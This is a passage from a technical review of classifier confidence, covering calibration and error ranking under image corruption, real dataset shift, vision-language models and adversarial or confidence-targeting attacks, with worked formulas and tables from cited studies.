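Researchers disagree about whether calibration or ranking matters more. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) calls AUROC, a measure of ranking, less interpretable and less useful for deployment than calibration. Jaeger and colleagues argue that anyone who only applies a cut-off needs good ranking but not calibration, because they can choose the cut-off on labelled data, for example so that at most 5% of accepted predictions are wrong. The disagreement is largely about how the confidence will be used. A doctor who weighs a stated 70% against other evidence needs that number to be accurate, while a system that sends the least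 confident fifth of its cases to a person only needs the cases to be ranked correctly. Both uses need a new check under distribution shift. When Jaeger and colleagues set a cut-off on clean CIFAR-100 images to limit the error rate to 15%, the error rate began to exceed that limit on corrupted images.

Since the tester rarely knows how others will use a model, there is a good case for reporting both calibration and ranking. Chidambaram and Ge advise always giving a proper score together with any calibration error. *RCProb* (2026), a study of simplified models extracted from ensembles of decision trees, supports this advice. The interpretable method with the lowest ECE had a mean confidence and accuracy of 0.72, but much worse Brier scores and NLL than its rivals. However, a proper score can't replace a ranking measure, because it mixes calibration with ranking and accuracy. *ShiftGuard* reports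 NLL, the Brier score, ECE with 15 bins, AUROC and AURC, along with the error rate among the most confident 50%, 70%, 80% and 90% of predictions. These error rates are probably the easiest of the measures for a non-specialist to use.

All these ranking measures, in their usual form, count every error equally, even in tasks such as malware detection where some errors matter far more than others. *UtilityBench* (2026), a benchmark for language models, proves that two systems can have the same error rate at every coverage, and hence the same AURC and excess AURC, while one system's errors do more harm. AUGRC can weight errors by how serious they are, but the tester must first know which classes the model confuses and decide how serious each confusion is.

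## Confidence under image corruption and real-world change

As images get noisier, darker or less like the training data, a classifier's accuracy falls, but its confidence usually falls more slowly. A classifier that was well calibrated on clean data therefore becomes overconfident. Temperature scaling, the usual remedy, corrects only part of this overconfidence when developers fit it on clean data.

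### Why confidence lags behind accuracy

Softmax confidence depends only on the differences between logits. If fog lowers every logit of a cat photograph by 1, the evidence for every class weakens, but the probability of "cat" stays the same. Because the softmax outputs must sum to one, the network cannot indicate that an image resembles none of its classes.

Training adds to the problem because it keeps widening the margin between the top logit and the others on the training images. If those images include no fog, the network doesn't learn to narrow its margins in fog. Corruption lowers accuracy by pushing images over the boundary between two classes, and an image can land far enough inside the wrong class that the margin is wide again.

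Long training probably makes the lag worse. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) followed a ResNet-50 through 200 passes over the CIFAR-10 training images. Its ECE was lowest at pass 60, then rose while accuracy improved only marginally. Images that the network had classified with low confidence at pass 60 ended up with nearly as much confidence as the easy ones. These measurements are from clean images, but a network that no longer has low confidence on its hardest clean images seems unlikely to lower its confidence enough on foggy ones.

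### Why a temperature fitted on clean data stops working

To see what the fitted temperature $T$ depends on, take a two-class classifier whose top logit exceeds the other by the same margin $m$ on every image. Its confidence is $1/(1+e^{-m/T})$, and NLL is lowest when this equals the accuracy $a$. Solving for $T$ gives

$$T = \frac{m}{\ln\bigl(a/(1-a)\bigr)}$$

The temperature is the margin, which determines confidence, divided by the log-odds of being right. It stays correct under a shift only if both shrink by the same factor. If corruption cuts the accuracy from 95% to 70% and the margin from 6 to 4.5, the correct temperature rises from about 2.0 to 5.3.

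| Images | Accuracy | Margin | Uncorrected confidence | Confidence at $T = 2.04$ | Temperature needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.95 | 6.0 | 0.998 | 0.95 | 2.04 |
| Corrupted | 0.70 | 4.5 | 0.989 | 0.90 | 5.31 |

The margin fell by a quarter, but it would have had to fall by 71% for the clean temperature to remain correct. Scaling with that temperature still reduces overconfidence on corrupted images from 0.29 to 0.20. Using the higher temperature everywhere would remove the rest, but it would lower confidence on clean images to 0.76, which is 0.19 too low, so no single temperature suits both sets of images.

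A developer who has labelled images from the new source can fit a new temperature on them. Recalibrating without such labels is harder.

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran the first large comparison of uncertainty methods under dataset shift. They tested image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with 16 types of corruption at five intensities. With temperature scaling, ECE was low under mild corruption and rose considerably as the corruption got stronger, but it stayed lower than with no correction. Ensembles, which average the probabilities of several separately trained networks, were best calibrated under strong corruption, and five networks gave most of the benefit. Single networks with twice as many filters did no better than the originals under medium to strong corruption, so the ensembles' advantage did not come from size alone.

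### Calibration on eight real shifts

Much has changed since 2019. Many developers now start from foundation models, networks that others have pre-trained on huge image collections, and fine-tune them for their own task. Researchers have also designed calibration methods specifically for shifted data. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, tested both developments on real shifts. They trained 420 models on eight tasks:

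| Dataset | Classes | Training images | Shifted test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living17 and Entity30 | 17 and 30 broad categories | Some subtypes of each category | Other subtypes |
| iWildCam | 182 wildlife classes | Cameras in some places | Cameras in other places |
| DomainNet | 345 kinds of object | Photographs | Clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, sketches |
| CameLyon | Tumour or no tumour | Tissue slides from three hospitals | Slides from two other hospitals, with different staining |
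| CXR | Diseased or no finding | One collection of chest X-rays | Another collection |
| RETINA | Five grades of diabetic eye disease | One collection of eye photographs | Two collections with other equipment and locations |
| EMBED | Four grades of breast density | One type of mammography scanner | Other scanners, plus a different image type from the first |

The study compared five training strategies. The first was ordinary training with negative log-likelihood (NLL) as the loss. The second, label smoothing, sets the target for the true class slightly below 1. The third, entropy regularization, rewards the network for spreading its probabilities, and the fourth combines label smoothing with entropy regularization. The fifth, focal loss, gives less weight to images that the network already classifies confidently. The study tested each strategy with each of ten post-hoc methods, which adjust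 confidence after training.

Without post-hoc correction, label smoothing combined with entropy regularization had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks and the lowest Brier score on six. On Living17 and Entity30, the combination had half the ECE of ordinary training. Neither technique was as consistent alone. But once the researchers added post-hoc correction, no other training strategy consistently beat ordinary training. Developers who can adjust confidence after training therefore have little reason to change how they train.

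The most effective adjustment for a single model was to add pictures of textures, unrelated to any of the tasks, to the clean images used to fit the temperature. The researchers labelled each texture as equally likely to belong to every class. The loss on these pictures is lowest when the classifier spreads its probability evenly, so adding them pulls the temperature up. Adding about a tenth as many textures as clean images usually gave a good balance between calibration on clean and shifted images. The method worked even for medical scans, which look nothing like the textures.

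The textures came from energy-based scaling (EBS), a method designed for shifted data. EBS summarizes each image's logits as a number called the energy and uses it to give the image its own temperature. In principle, this avoids the limits of using one temperature for every image. But when Roschewitz and colleagues gave ordinary temperature scaling the same textures, it did at least as well as EBS. The differences between post-hoc methods were not statistically significant once all of them had the textures. Most of the benefit attributed to EBS therefore came from its extra data.

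However, the researchers saw a trade-off between calibration on shifted and clean images on five tasks (Living17, Entity30, RETINA, CameLyon and CXR), and methods that used textures sometimes had a much higher ECE on clean images. The two-class example above shows why a higher temperature would increase ECE on clean images. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the classifier will receive shifted images, which developers may not know in advance.

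Models fine-tuned from foundation models such as DINOv2 and CLIP were much better calibrated under shift than models trained from scratch, regardless of the post-hoc calibration method. A separate comparison of model sizes indicated that the improvement came from pre-training rather than larger networks. Post-hoc calibration still helped, and temperature scaling with textures gave these models the best average of clean and shifted calibration on six of the eight tasks.

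Ensembles of three models were also better calibrated than their members, both for models trained from scratch and for foundation models. The advice about textures reverses for ensembles, because adding textures often worsened their calibration under shift, on RETINA, EMBED and CameLyon for example, and hurt calibration on clean images even more. Scaling each member before averaging gave better calibration under shift, while scaling the averaged probabilities gave better calibration on clean images in five tasks.

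Simple arithmetic probably explains much of this. An ensemble averages its members' class probabilities, so its highest probability cannot exceed the average of their highest probabilities. Its confidence is therefore no higher than the members' mean confidence, but its accuracy is usually higher than theirs. If the members are calibrated on clean images, the ensemble tends to be underconfident on those images, which partly offsets the overconfidence caused by a shift. Scaling the ensemble after averaging removes this offset, while including textures in the scaling data lowers the members' confidence more than necessary. The best results overall came from fine-tuning foundation models, scaling each one on clean data without textures, and then averaging their predictions.

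### Confidence in vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and writes its answer as text. The answer doesn't come from a fixed list of classes, so testers must choose what to count as confidence. They can use the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens (words or pieces of words) in its answer, or ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage.

*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (Erol, 2026) uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities as its measure of confidence. For a two-token answer with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, this is √0.36 = 0.6. Erol tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model with about 7.6 billion parameters, compressed to 4-bit precision, on 2,000 questions about clean photographs. All 2,000 answers fell in the top confidence bin, with a mean confidence of 0.999, but only 55.6% were right, giving an expected calibration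 error (ECE) of 0.443. All 2,000 captions in a second task also fell in the top bin, but the ECE was only 0.087 because Erol counted 91% of them as right. The 91% is generous, since a caption needed to share only one content word with the reference.

Erol acknowledges that the method used to extract confidence affects these numbers. Averaging token probabilities mixes confidence in the answer with confidence in its wording. In short answers, the probability of the leading token can approach 1 simply because fine-tuning has made the model's outputs sharply peaked. In long captions, less predictable words lower the average, which probably helps explain why a much smaller model, SmolVLM2-500M, looked badly underconfident, with an ECE of 0.431 at 92.2% accuracy. Erol suggests that the probability of the first token would be a cleaner measure for yes-or-no questions, but maintains that Qwen2.5-VL-7B's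 confidence would still be saturated under any reasonable measure.

Erol also concludes that this confidence cannot separate right answers from wrong ones. The bins alone do not establish that, because right answers could still have slightly higher confidence than wrong ones within the top bin. Testing this requires a measure of ranking such as AUROC.

Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, did measure AUROC, on a smaller model from the same family. Qwen2-VL-2B answered four-option questions about 100 photographs of food, first clean and then with six kinds of degradation at three severities. Ferdous compared the percentage the model stated with its internal confidence, measured here as the arithmetic mean of its token probabilities. Mean stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions. Internal confidence was also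 high in nearly all of them, but it was much better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. Under strong glare, where the model made 13 mistakes, the AUROC was 0.91 for internal confidence and 0.69 for stated confidence. After heavy downscaling, where it made eight mistakes, the AUROC was 0.95 for internal confidence and 0.50 for stated confidence.

Some of the other comparisons are less reliable. On clean images, the AUROCs were 0.92 and 0.49, but the model made only one mistake, so each figure depends on where that one wrong answer ranked by confidence. A second model, SmolVLM, gave a readable percentage in only one of five trials, and its internal confidence ranked answers less well.

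Neither stated nor internal confidence reliably signaled errors under severe underexposure. When Ferdous reduced brightness to 15% and added noise, accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.22, roughly chance level, while stated confidence fell by 0.03 and internal confidence by 0.06. Internal confidence had an AUROC of 0.62 for detecting errors, with a 95% interval that included chance. SmolVLM's accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.42, and its internal confidence was no better at detecting errors. Ferdous recommends checking image quality before running the model, since no confidence threshold would catch these failures.

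In the same experiment, a temperature fitted to clean data made calibration worse in severe low light. On clean images, the model was right 99% of the time but its confidence was about 0.90, so the best temperature was 0.50, which raises confidence. This reduced the clean ECE from 0.090 to 0.002 but increased the ECE in severe low light from 0.650 to 0.756, because the model was already overconfident on dark images. If we treat its confidence of 0.87 on those images as a two-class probability, a temperature of 0.50 raises it to 0.98, which is 0.76 above the accuracy of 0.22.

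Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, used 849 multiple-choice questions and applied a softmax to the model's scores for the options. This avoids the problem of combining tokens and gives confidence the same meaning as in an ordinary classifier. They tested 13 models under 19 corruptions at five severities and compared each corrupted image with its clean version.

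In 83% of these pairs, the answer was right both times or wrong both times, and confidence hardly changed, falling by an average of 0.019 where the answer stayed right and 0.006 where it stayed wrong. In another 12%, corruption turned a right answer into a wrong one, and Sui and colleagues report that the gap between confidence and correctness grew by an average of 0.679. The gap is 1 minus the confidence for a right answer and the confidence itself for a wrong one, so the new wrong answers must have had a mean confidence of at least 0.679. The researchers chose questions whose answers were sensitive to corruption, so right answers would turn wrong less often on ordinary questions.

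All three studies used open models, and the two that compared ways of extracting confidence or reported token-based calibration used models with fewer than eight billion parameters. They provide little evidence about the largest current systems.

### How well confidence ranks errors under shift

Confidence scores can still rank predictions well after a shift, even if they are no longer calibrated. Jaeger and colleagues built the FD-Shifts benchmark to test this. It compares plain softmax confidence with methods from several research fields, on corruptions, new hospitals, new camera locations and unfamiliar subtypes of known classes. The table gives AURC, which reflects both accuracy and ranking, for some of the methods. Values are multiplied by 1,000, and lower is better.

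| Network | Source of confidence | New wildlife cameras | New hospital | CIFAR-10 corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Plain softmax | 69.5 | 143 | 93.0 |
| Convolutional | Softmax averaged over dropout | 65.9 | 151 | 81.4 |
| Convolutional | ConfidNet | 144 | 132 | 88.8 |
| Vision transformer | Plain softmax | 70.6 | 62.5 | 9.8 |
| Vision transformer | Softmax averaged over dropout | 145 | 304 | 18.2 |
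| Vision transformer | Mahalanobis distance | 170 | 95.1 | 16.0 |

Some methods beat plain softmax on particular shifts, but none beat it on all of them. ConfidNet, an extra network trained to predict whether the classifier is right, beat softmax on slides from a new hospital but did twice as badly as softmax on new wildlife cameras. Averaging over dropout, which means running the network 50 times with random parts switched off, helped the convolutional network on two of these three shifts but hurt the transformer on all three. The main exception to softmax's good results was images from entirely new classes, which the classifier cannot label correctly. Methods based on raw logits or on distances, such as the Mahalanobis distance between an image's internal features and those of the training classes, often did better on these images.

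Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding often makes softmax confidence perform worse in tests than it should. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds very high confidences to exactly 1, so they can no longer be ranked. On clean CIFAR-10 images, this affected 82% of the transformer's predictions and lowered its AUROC from 0.95 to 0.86. Computing the softmax in 64-bit precision, or dividing the logits by a temperature first, largely avoids the loss. If a model's confidence is always close to 1, testers should rule out rounding before concluding that the confidence contains no information.

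Softmax confidence can miss signs that an image is unlike the training images of its predicted class, a weakness Shin and Kim set out to address. Just before its final layer, the vision transformer in their main experiments describes each image by 768 numbers, called features. Confidence reduces these to a single number, so for any given image, a small change in the features affects confidence only if it has some component along one particular direction. Small changes in the other 767 directions leave confidence practically the same, even if they make the image look unlike any training image of the predicted class. An image can therefore get high confidence from a few features typical of a class even when the rest are atypical of it.

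This argument shows that softmax confidence discards information, but not that the information would help. Shin and Kim therefore tested which parts improved ranking when combined with confidence. Features that separate the classes added almost nothing, because confidence already reflects them. What helped was whether the remaining features looked normal for the predicted class. Their method, CANARY, measures this without retraining the classifier:

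1. Collect the features of correctly classified training images, find the 512 directions in which they vary most, and remove those directions.
2. For a new image, measure the distance between what remains of its features and the 100th-nearest training image of the predicted class.
3. Convert both this distance and the softmax confidence into percentiles, using correctly classified clean images as the reference.
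4. Combine the logarithms of the two percentiles, giving softmax confidence a weight between 0.70 and 0.95, chosen on clean data.

The evaluation of CANARY covered five networks, each under 77 conditions, of which 75 were combinations of corruption type and severity from ImageNet-C and two were sets of real images. CANARY matched or improved on softmax confidence in 382 of the 385 cases by excess AURC and in 379 by AUROC. The largest drop in AUROC was 0.0002.

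CANARY's improvements were also mostly small. Averaged over all conditions, AUROC rose from 0.8537 to 0.8545 for the main vision transformer and from 0.8318 to 0.8406 for EfficientNet-B4, the network whose softmax confidence ranked worst on clean data. None of the other 18 methods beat softmax on average for the vision transformer, which is consistent with FD-Shifts. CANARY is therefore a safe but modest addition. It also cannot catch an image that looks typical of the wrong class in every respect, because there is nothing unusual to measure.

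### Where corruption benchmarks and real shifts disagree

Ensembles improve calibration on both corruption benchmarks and real shifts, but good benchmark results were poor evidence that two newer methods, EBS and density-aware calibration (DAC), would beat simpler ones in a new hospital. EBS had the best published results on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, particularly when combined with DAC, which adjusts the temperature for images whose features lie far from familiar ones. On real shifts, Roschewitz and colleagues found that DAC helped considerably with new mammography scanners but made calibration worse for some methods on tissue slides from new hospitals. It made little difference on Living17, Entity30 and chest X-rays.

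Shin and Kim found a similar disagreement when designing CANARY. Comparing an image's features with those of the whole training set was enough on corrupted images. On real images, this was much less useful, and for the vision transformer it made ranking worse on one set. Comparing the features only with those of the predicted class kept working. A developer who tested only on ImageNet-C would have had no reason to prefer this better design. The count of 382 out of 385 has the same limitation, because 375 of the 385 cases are synthetic corruptions.

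Their results show how much the AUROC of plain softmax confidence depends on the test set. The table gives this AUROC for clean images, the four groups of corruptions in ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R (paintings, cartoons and other renditions) and ImageNet-A (unaltered photographs that classifiers often misclassify).

| Network | Clean | ImageNet-C groups | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
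| ViT-B/16 | 0.88 | 0.85–0.86 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Swin-B | 0.86 | 0.82–0.84 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.88 | 0.83–0.85 | 0.82 | 0.55 |

Confidence still ranks correct predictions above errors well under corruption and nearly as well on renditions, but on ImageNet-A, ResNet-50's confidence does this little better than chance. ImageNet-A includes only images that an earlier ResNet-50 misclassified, so it is not a fair sample of real photographs. But it does contain ordinary-looking photographs that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence, which are the errors that matter most to someone relying on a confidence threshold. A good AUROC on ImageNet-C does not reveal these errors.

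## Confidence under adversarial attack

An adversarial attack, unlike fog or blur, is designed to optimize an objective, and the model's confidence on the attacked images depends heavily on that objective. Two attacks with the same perturbation limit can both reduce a model's accuracy to zero, even though one leaves the model 99% confident in its errors and the other leaves it only about 50% confident.

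### How the attack's goal sets the confidence

Most attacks try to raise the cross-entropy loss, which for a single image is $-\ln p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the true class. Its derivatives with respect to the logits are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_y} = p_y - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j} = p_j \quad (j \ne y)$$

Raising the loss therefore means lowering the true class's logit and raising the others, each in proportion to its current probability. The leading wrong class's logit is raised the most, so probability tends to collect there. The formulas stay the same after the predicted label flips, so an attack that follows them for a fixed number of steps keeps pushing the image deeper into the wrong class.

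Take a two-class model whose true logit starts 4 above the other, and suppose each step of the attack reduces this margin by 1.

| Step | Margin | Loss | Prediction | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.02 | right | 0.98 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.13 | right | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.69 | tie | 0.50 |
| 5 | −1 | 1.31 | wrong | 0.73 |
| 6 | −2 | 2.13 | wrong | 0.88 |
| 10 | −6 | 6.00 | wrong | 0.998 |

An attack that runs for all ten steps ends with a confidence of 0.998. One that stops as soon as the label flips ends at step 5 with 0.73, and with smaller steps it would end closer to 0.50. At the decision boundary the top two classes are tied, so neither can have a probability above 0.5, however many classes there are. If every image in a test set behaved like this one, accuracy would be zero under both attacks. ECE equals mean confidence when accuracy is zero, so the same model would have an ECE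 of 0.998 under the first attack and 0.73 under the second.

The choice of loss also matters when there are more than two classes. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2020) points out that maximizing cross-entropy is the same as minimizing confidence in the true class, and instead uses an attack that maximizes confidence in any wrong class. Minimizing confidence in the true class doesn't necessarily produce high confidence in a wrong one. If an attack on a ten-class model lowers $p_y$ to 0.01, the most probable wrong class could have a probability anywhere from 0.11 to 0.99.

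AutoAttack is a particularly awkward source of confidence figures because its four attacks have different goals. Croce and colleagues explain that even the two PGD variants differ, with one raising cross-entropy and the other raising a loss based on differences between logits. Each error comes from whichever attack succeeded first on that image, so the average confidence mixes the results of all four attacks in proportions that vary from model to model. For images that survive all four, the tester must also choose which version to use when measuring confidence.

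A confidence figure under attack means little unless the report names the attack and gives its loss, stopping rule, perturbation budget and number of steps. Even then, the attack may have been weak because the model was very confident, which can make the loss gradient almost zero.

### Ordinary and adversarially trained models compared

Grabinski and colleagues made the largest comparison of confidence in robust and ordinary models. They took 71 adversarially trained models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet from the RobustBench leaderboard and obtained an ordinary counterpart for each network design. They trained the CIFAR counterparts themselves, without adversarial training or extra data. They recorded every model's confidence on clean images, under PGD, and under Squares, the gradient-free attack from AutoAttack. They describe Squares as changing an image at random until the label flips.

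The ordinary models were highly confident in nearly all their predictions, right or wrong. Under PGD, they were on average more confident in their wrong predictions than in their right ones, on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The adversarially trained models were less confident overall, and under PGD they were still more confident on average in their right predictions than in their wrong ones.

The attack's goal probably explains much of this reversal. Suppose PGD lowers every margin by 10, as in the table above. An image that starts with a margin of 4 is then misclassified with confidence 0.998. One that starts at 12 had the higher confidence before the attack and is still classified correctly, but its margin falls to 2 and its confidence to 0.88. In an adversarially trained model, the same budget moves the margin much less. If it lowers margins by 3, an image that starts at 2 is misclassified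 with confidence 0.73 and one that starts at 6 stays correct with confidence 0.95, so the correct prediction still has the higher confidence.

Grabinski and colleagues give AUROCs for six CIFAR-10 networks:

| Network | Training | Clean | PGD | Squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| ResNet-18, new downsampling | Adversarial | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
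| WideResNet-28-10 | Ordinary | 0.93 | 0.28 | 0.91 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Adversarial | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| WideResNet-28-10, learnable activation | Adversarial | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Under PGD, the ordinary ResNet-18's AUROC of 0.09 is far worse than chance. Its wrong predictions usually had higher confidence than its correct ones, so accepting the most confident predictions first would mean accepting mostly errors. On clean images, confidence separated correct predictions from errors slightly better in the ordinary networks than in the adversarially trained ones.

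Oddly, the adversarially trained networks score higher under attack than on clean images, even though PGD also pushes images whose predicted class it fails to change towards the decision boundary. It is unclear from the caption whether the right predictions in this comparison come from attacked or clean images. In a separate test, Grabinski and colleagues compare right predictions on clean images with wrong ones on attacked images, which are easier to tell apart. I would trust the contrast with the ordinary networks under PGD but treat the exact values near 0.98 with more caution.

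Under the Squares attack, the ordinary models were at least as accurate as the robust ones on the CIFAR sets, and Grabinski and colleagues conclude that robust models overfit the attacks they trained on. But on ImageNet, the ordinary network's accuracy fell from 76% to 11% under Squares, while the five robust networks kept between 42% and 61%. The attack may have been too weak on the CIFAR images, which would explain the difference between the datasets equally well.

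Two network designs had unusually low confidence with or without adversarial training. One normalizes its features and final-layer weights, and the other is an ensemble of three pre-trained networks. Low confidence can therefore come from the architecture rather than the training, which is why the study needed matched pairs. The new downsampling and activation layers in the table also seem to help, although the evidence for the activation comes from a single model.

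### A calibration error that does not fit

Grabinski and colleagues also report a mean ECE for their CIFAR-10 models:

| Models | Clean | PGD | Squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Adversarially trained | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

The value of 0.67 on clean images is incompatible with the standard definition of ECE. The ordinary models had clean accuracies between 76% and 96%. At 90% accuracy, wrong predictions can contribute at most 0.10 to the ECE. A value of 0.67 would therefore require the mean confidence on right predictions to be at least 0.63 below 1, or no higher than 0.37. But the same paper shows that nearly all the ordinary models were highly confident.

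The figure is also strangely similar for clean images, where most predictions are right, and PGD images, where most are wrong. Neither the footnotes nor the appendix explains this. The cause may be the paper's formula for ECE, which raises each gap to a power $p$, averages the results and takes the $p$-th root. With $p = 1$ this is the usual ECE, but as $p$ grows it approaches the largest gap in any bin, which could well be 0.67 if that bin is nearly empty. The paper doesn't give the value of $p$ used for its table, so this explanation is a guess.

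On CIFAR-100 under PGD, the mean ECE was 0.22 for the ordinary models and 0.23 for the robust ones, although the robust models' ECE is described in the caption as significantly lower on all samples. Grabinski and colleagues caution that ECE is not meaningful in this case because accuracy is too low. Their evidence about confidence on wrong predictions doesn't depend on these ECE values.

### Robust models are often underconfident on clean images

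Croce and colleagues measured the calibration of the RobustBench models on clean CIFAR-10 images, using 15 equal-width bins. The ordinary model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4%. The models trained against per-pixel attacks averaged 21%, and one reached 70%.

Most of the models were underconfident. Croce and colleagues searched for the temperature that minimized each model's ECE, and for most robust models it was below 1, which raises confidence. Only the ordinary model and a robust model trained to maximize the margin were overconfident. Temperature scaling removed much, but not all, of the difference between robust and ordinary models.

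The model with an ECE of 70% is probably the one with normalized features and weights that stood out in Grabinski and colleagues' comparison. This normalization makes each logit a cosine, which lies between −1 and 1. Unless the network multiplies the logits by a constant, its confidence with ten classes can't exceed $e/(e + 9e^{-1}) \approx 0.45$. A model with 85% accuracy would then be badly calibrated even if it ranked its predictions perfectly, and a suitable temperature would fix most of the miscalibration.

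Calibration was better for models trained against attacks that limit the overall (Euclidean) size of the change rather than the change to each pixel. Most were still underconfident, but one had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 1.4% before temperature scaling, compared with 3.7% for the ordinary model. After scaling, a different robust model had the lowest ECE at 1.0%, compared with 1.1% for the ordinary model.

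These results are compatible with the phrase "less over-confident" in Grabinski and colleagues' title, because they use overconfidence to mean average confidence on wrong predictions. That average falls when a model becomes less confident about everything, but the same change makes the model underconfident on clean images, where it is usually right. Grabinski and colleagues acknowledge that adversarially trained models are not always better calibrated than ordinary ones, "especially on clean data".

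Adversarial training probably causes the underconfidence. Its target is full confidence in the correct class, but the network can't reach this on attacked images, many of which it still misclassifies. It learns a level of confidence that suits those images but is too low for clean ones.

Correcting a robust model's underconfidence on clean images can make it more overconfident under attack. Suppose a two-class robust model has 85% accuracy and a confidence of 0.70 on clean images, and 55% accuracy and a confidence of 0.60 on attacked ones. Scaling with a temperature of 0.49 raises the clean confidence to 0.85, which matches the accuracy, but it also raises the attacked confidence to 0.70, so overconfidence under attack grows from 0.05 to 0.15. Developers should therefore remeasure a robust model's calibration under attack after applying temperature scaling.

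### Attacks that leave every label intact

An attacker can also target confidence. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, study attacks that change a classifier's confidence without changing any predicted class. These attacks leave accuracy unchanged, so a robustness test that measures only accuracy can't detect them. They credit Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) with first identifying this kind of threat.

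Their attack proposes a small change to the image and keeps it only if it moves confidence in the desired direction and leaves the predicted class alone. It then repeats the process from the new image. They built one version on the Square Attack, which only needs to query the model for its outputs, and another on PGD, which needs its gradients. There are four variants:

- The underconfidence attack reduces the gap between the top two probabilities.
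- The overconfidence attack pushes the top probability towards 1.
- The maximum miscalibration attack lowers confidence on right predictions and raises it on wrong ones, so the attacker must know the true classes.
- The random confidence attack gives each image a random target confidence.

The table shows results on CIFAR-100 for the query-based version. The ResNet-50 kept its accuracy of 88.1% throughout, and the vision transformer its 93.5%.

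| Attack | ResNet-50 mean confidence | ResNet-50 ECE | Transformer mean confidence | Transformer ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.916 | 0.052 | 0.882 | 0.064 |
| Underconfidence | 0.465 | 0.540 | 0.404 | 0.572 |
| Overconfidence | 0.996 | 0.124 | 0.974 | 0.043 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 0.502 | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.616 |
| Random confidence | 0.514 | 0.558 | 0.471 | 0.549 |

The overconfidence attack can make a confidence threshold useless by bringing every confidence close to 1, yet it looks harmless when measured by ECE. If every confidence is 1, ECE equals the error rate, which is only about 0.12 for the ResNet-50. The transformer's ECE fell because the model had been underconfident before the attack. The test should therefore include a ranking measure as well as ECE.

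Maximum miscalibration has a simple theoretical limit. For a classifier with accuracy $a$ and $K$ classes, the worst case is a confidence of 1 on every wrong prediction and $1/K$ on every right one:

$$\mathrm{ECE}_{\max} = (1-a) + a\left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right) = 1 - \frac{a}{K}$$

The theoretical maximum ECE for the ResNet-50 is 0.99, well above the 0.606 in the table. Obadinma and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the limited number of attack steps. Their stopping rule probably contributes too, because the underconfidence part of the attack stops when the top two probabilities are nearly equal. That can happen with both close to 0.5, long before the top one falls to 0.01. If the wrong predictions reached a confidence of 1, the mean confidence of 0.502 implies a confidence of about 0.43 on the correct ones. The ECE would then be about 0.62, close to the observed value.

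These attacks needed few queries. The median number to reach maximum miscalibration was about 42 on the ResNet-50 and 63 on the transformer. On a traffic-sign dataset, where the ResNet-50 was 97.2% accurate, the median was about 102 and the ECE rose from 0.019 to 0.419. Obadinma and colleagues found that a perturbation budget of 0.05 or less, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, was enough for severe miscalibration, though 0.05 is about 13/255, which is larger than the usual CIFAR-10 budget.

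Lowering confidence is easier than raising it. Starting from images with about 90% confidence, the attack on the ResNet-50 needed an average of 8.5 queries to lower confidence by ten percentage points and 36.5 to raise it by the same amount. For the transformer, the averages were 20 and 884. The softmax explains part of this difference. With two classes, going from 0.90 to 0.80 changes the logit margin by 0.81, while going from 0.90 to 0.99 changes it by 2.40.

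Methods for detecting adversarial images often miss these attacks. On CIFAR-100, three detectors had AUROCs of 0.90, 0.998 and 1.00 against the ordinary Square Attack, but 0.55, 0.89 and 0.72 against the maximum miscalibration version. But the same detectors still had AUROCs between 0.87 and 0.99 against the PGD version on traffic signs.

Obadinma and colleagues also tested defences against maximum miscalibration. The table gives some of the CIFAR-100 results. All rows except the last are for a ResNet-50.

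| Defence | Accuracy | ECE before attack | ECE after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 0.880 | 0.034 | 0.643 |
| Adversarial training | 0.790 | 0.035 | 0.431 |
| Training on calibration attacks | 0.842 | 0.048 | 0.504 |
| Adversarial Attack Against Attackers | 0.880 | 0.038 | 0.225 |
| Compression scaling | 0.880 | 0.051 | 0.218 |
| Three RobustBench models | 0.622–0.690 | 0.137–0.190 | 0.209–0.248 |

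Temperature scaling gave excellent calibration before the attack but didn't protect against it. The RobustBench models changed least under attack, but they were less accurate and already poorly calibrated before it.

Compression scaling, one of two defences that Obadinma and colleagues designed, had the lowest ECE after the attack among the ResNet-50 defences. It maps low confidences into a narrow range of high ones, on the assumption that an accurate classifier is usually right. This corrects underconfidence on right predictions, but it can achieve a low ECE without helping to identify the wrong ones. A constant confidence of 0.88 would have an ECE of zero on the same images. The study evaluates the defences with ECE and another calibration measure, so its results don't show whether confidence still ranks predictions usefully.

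### Guarantees on confidence

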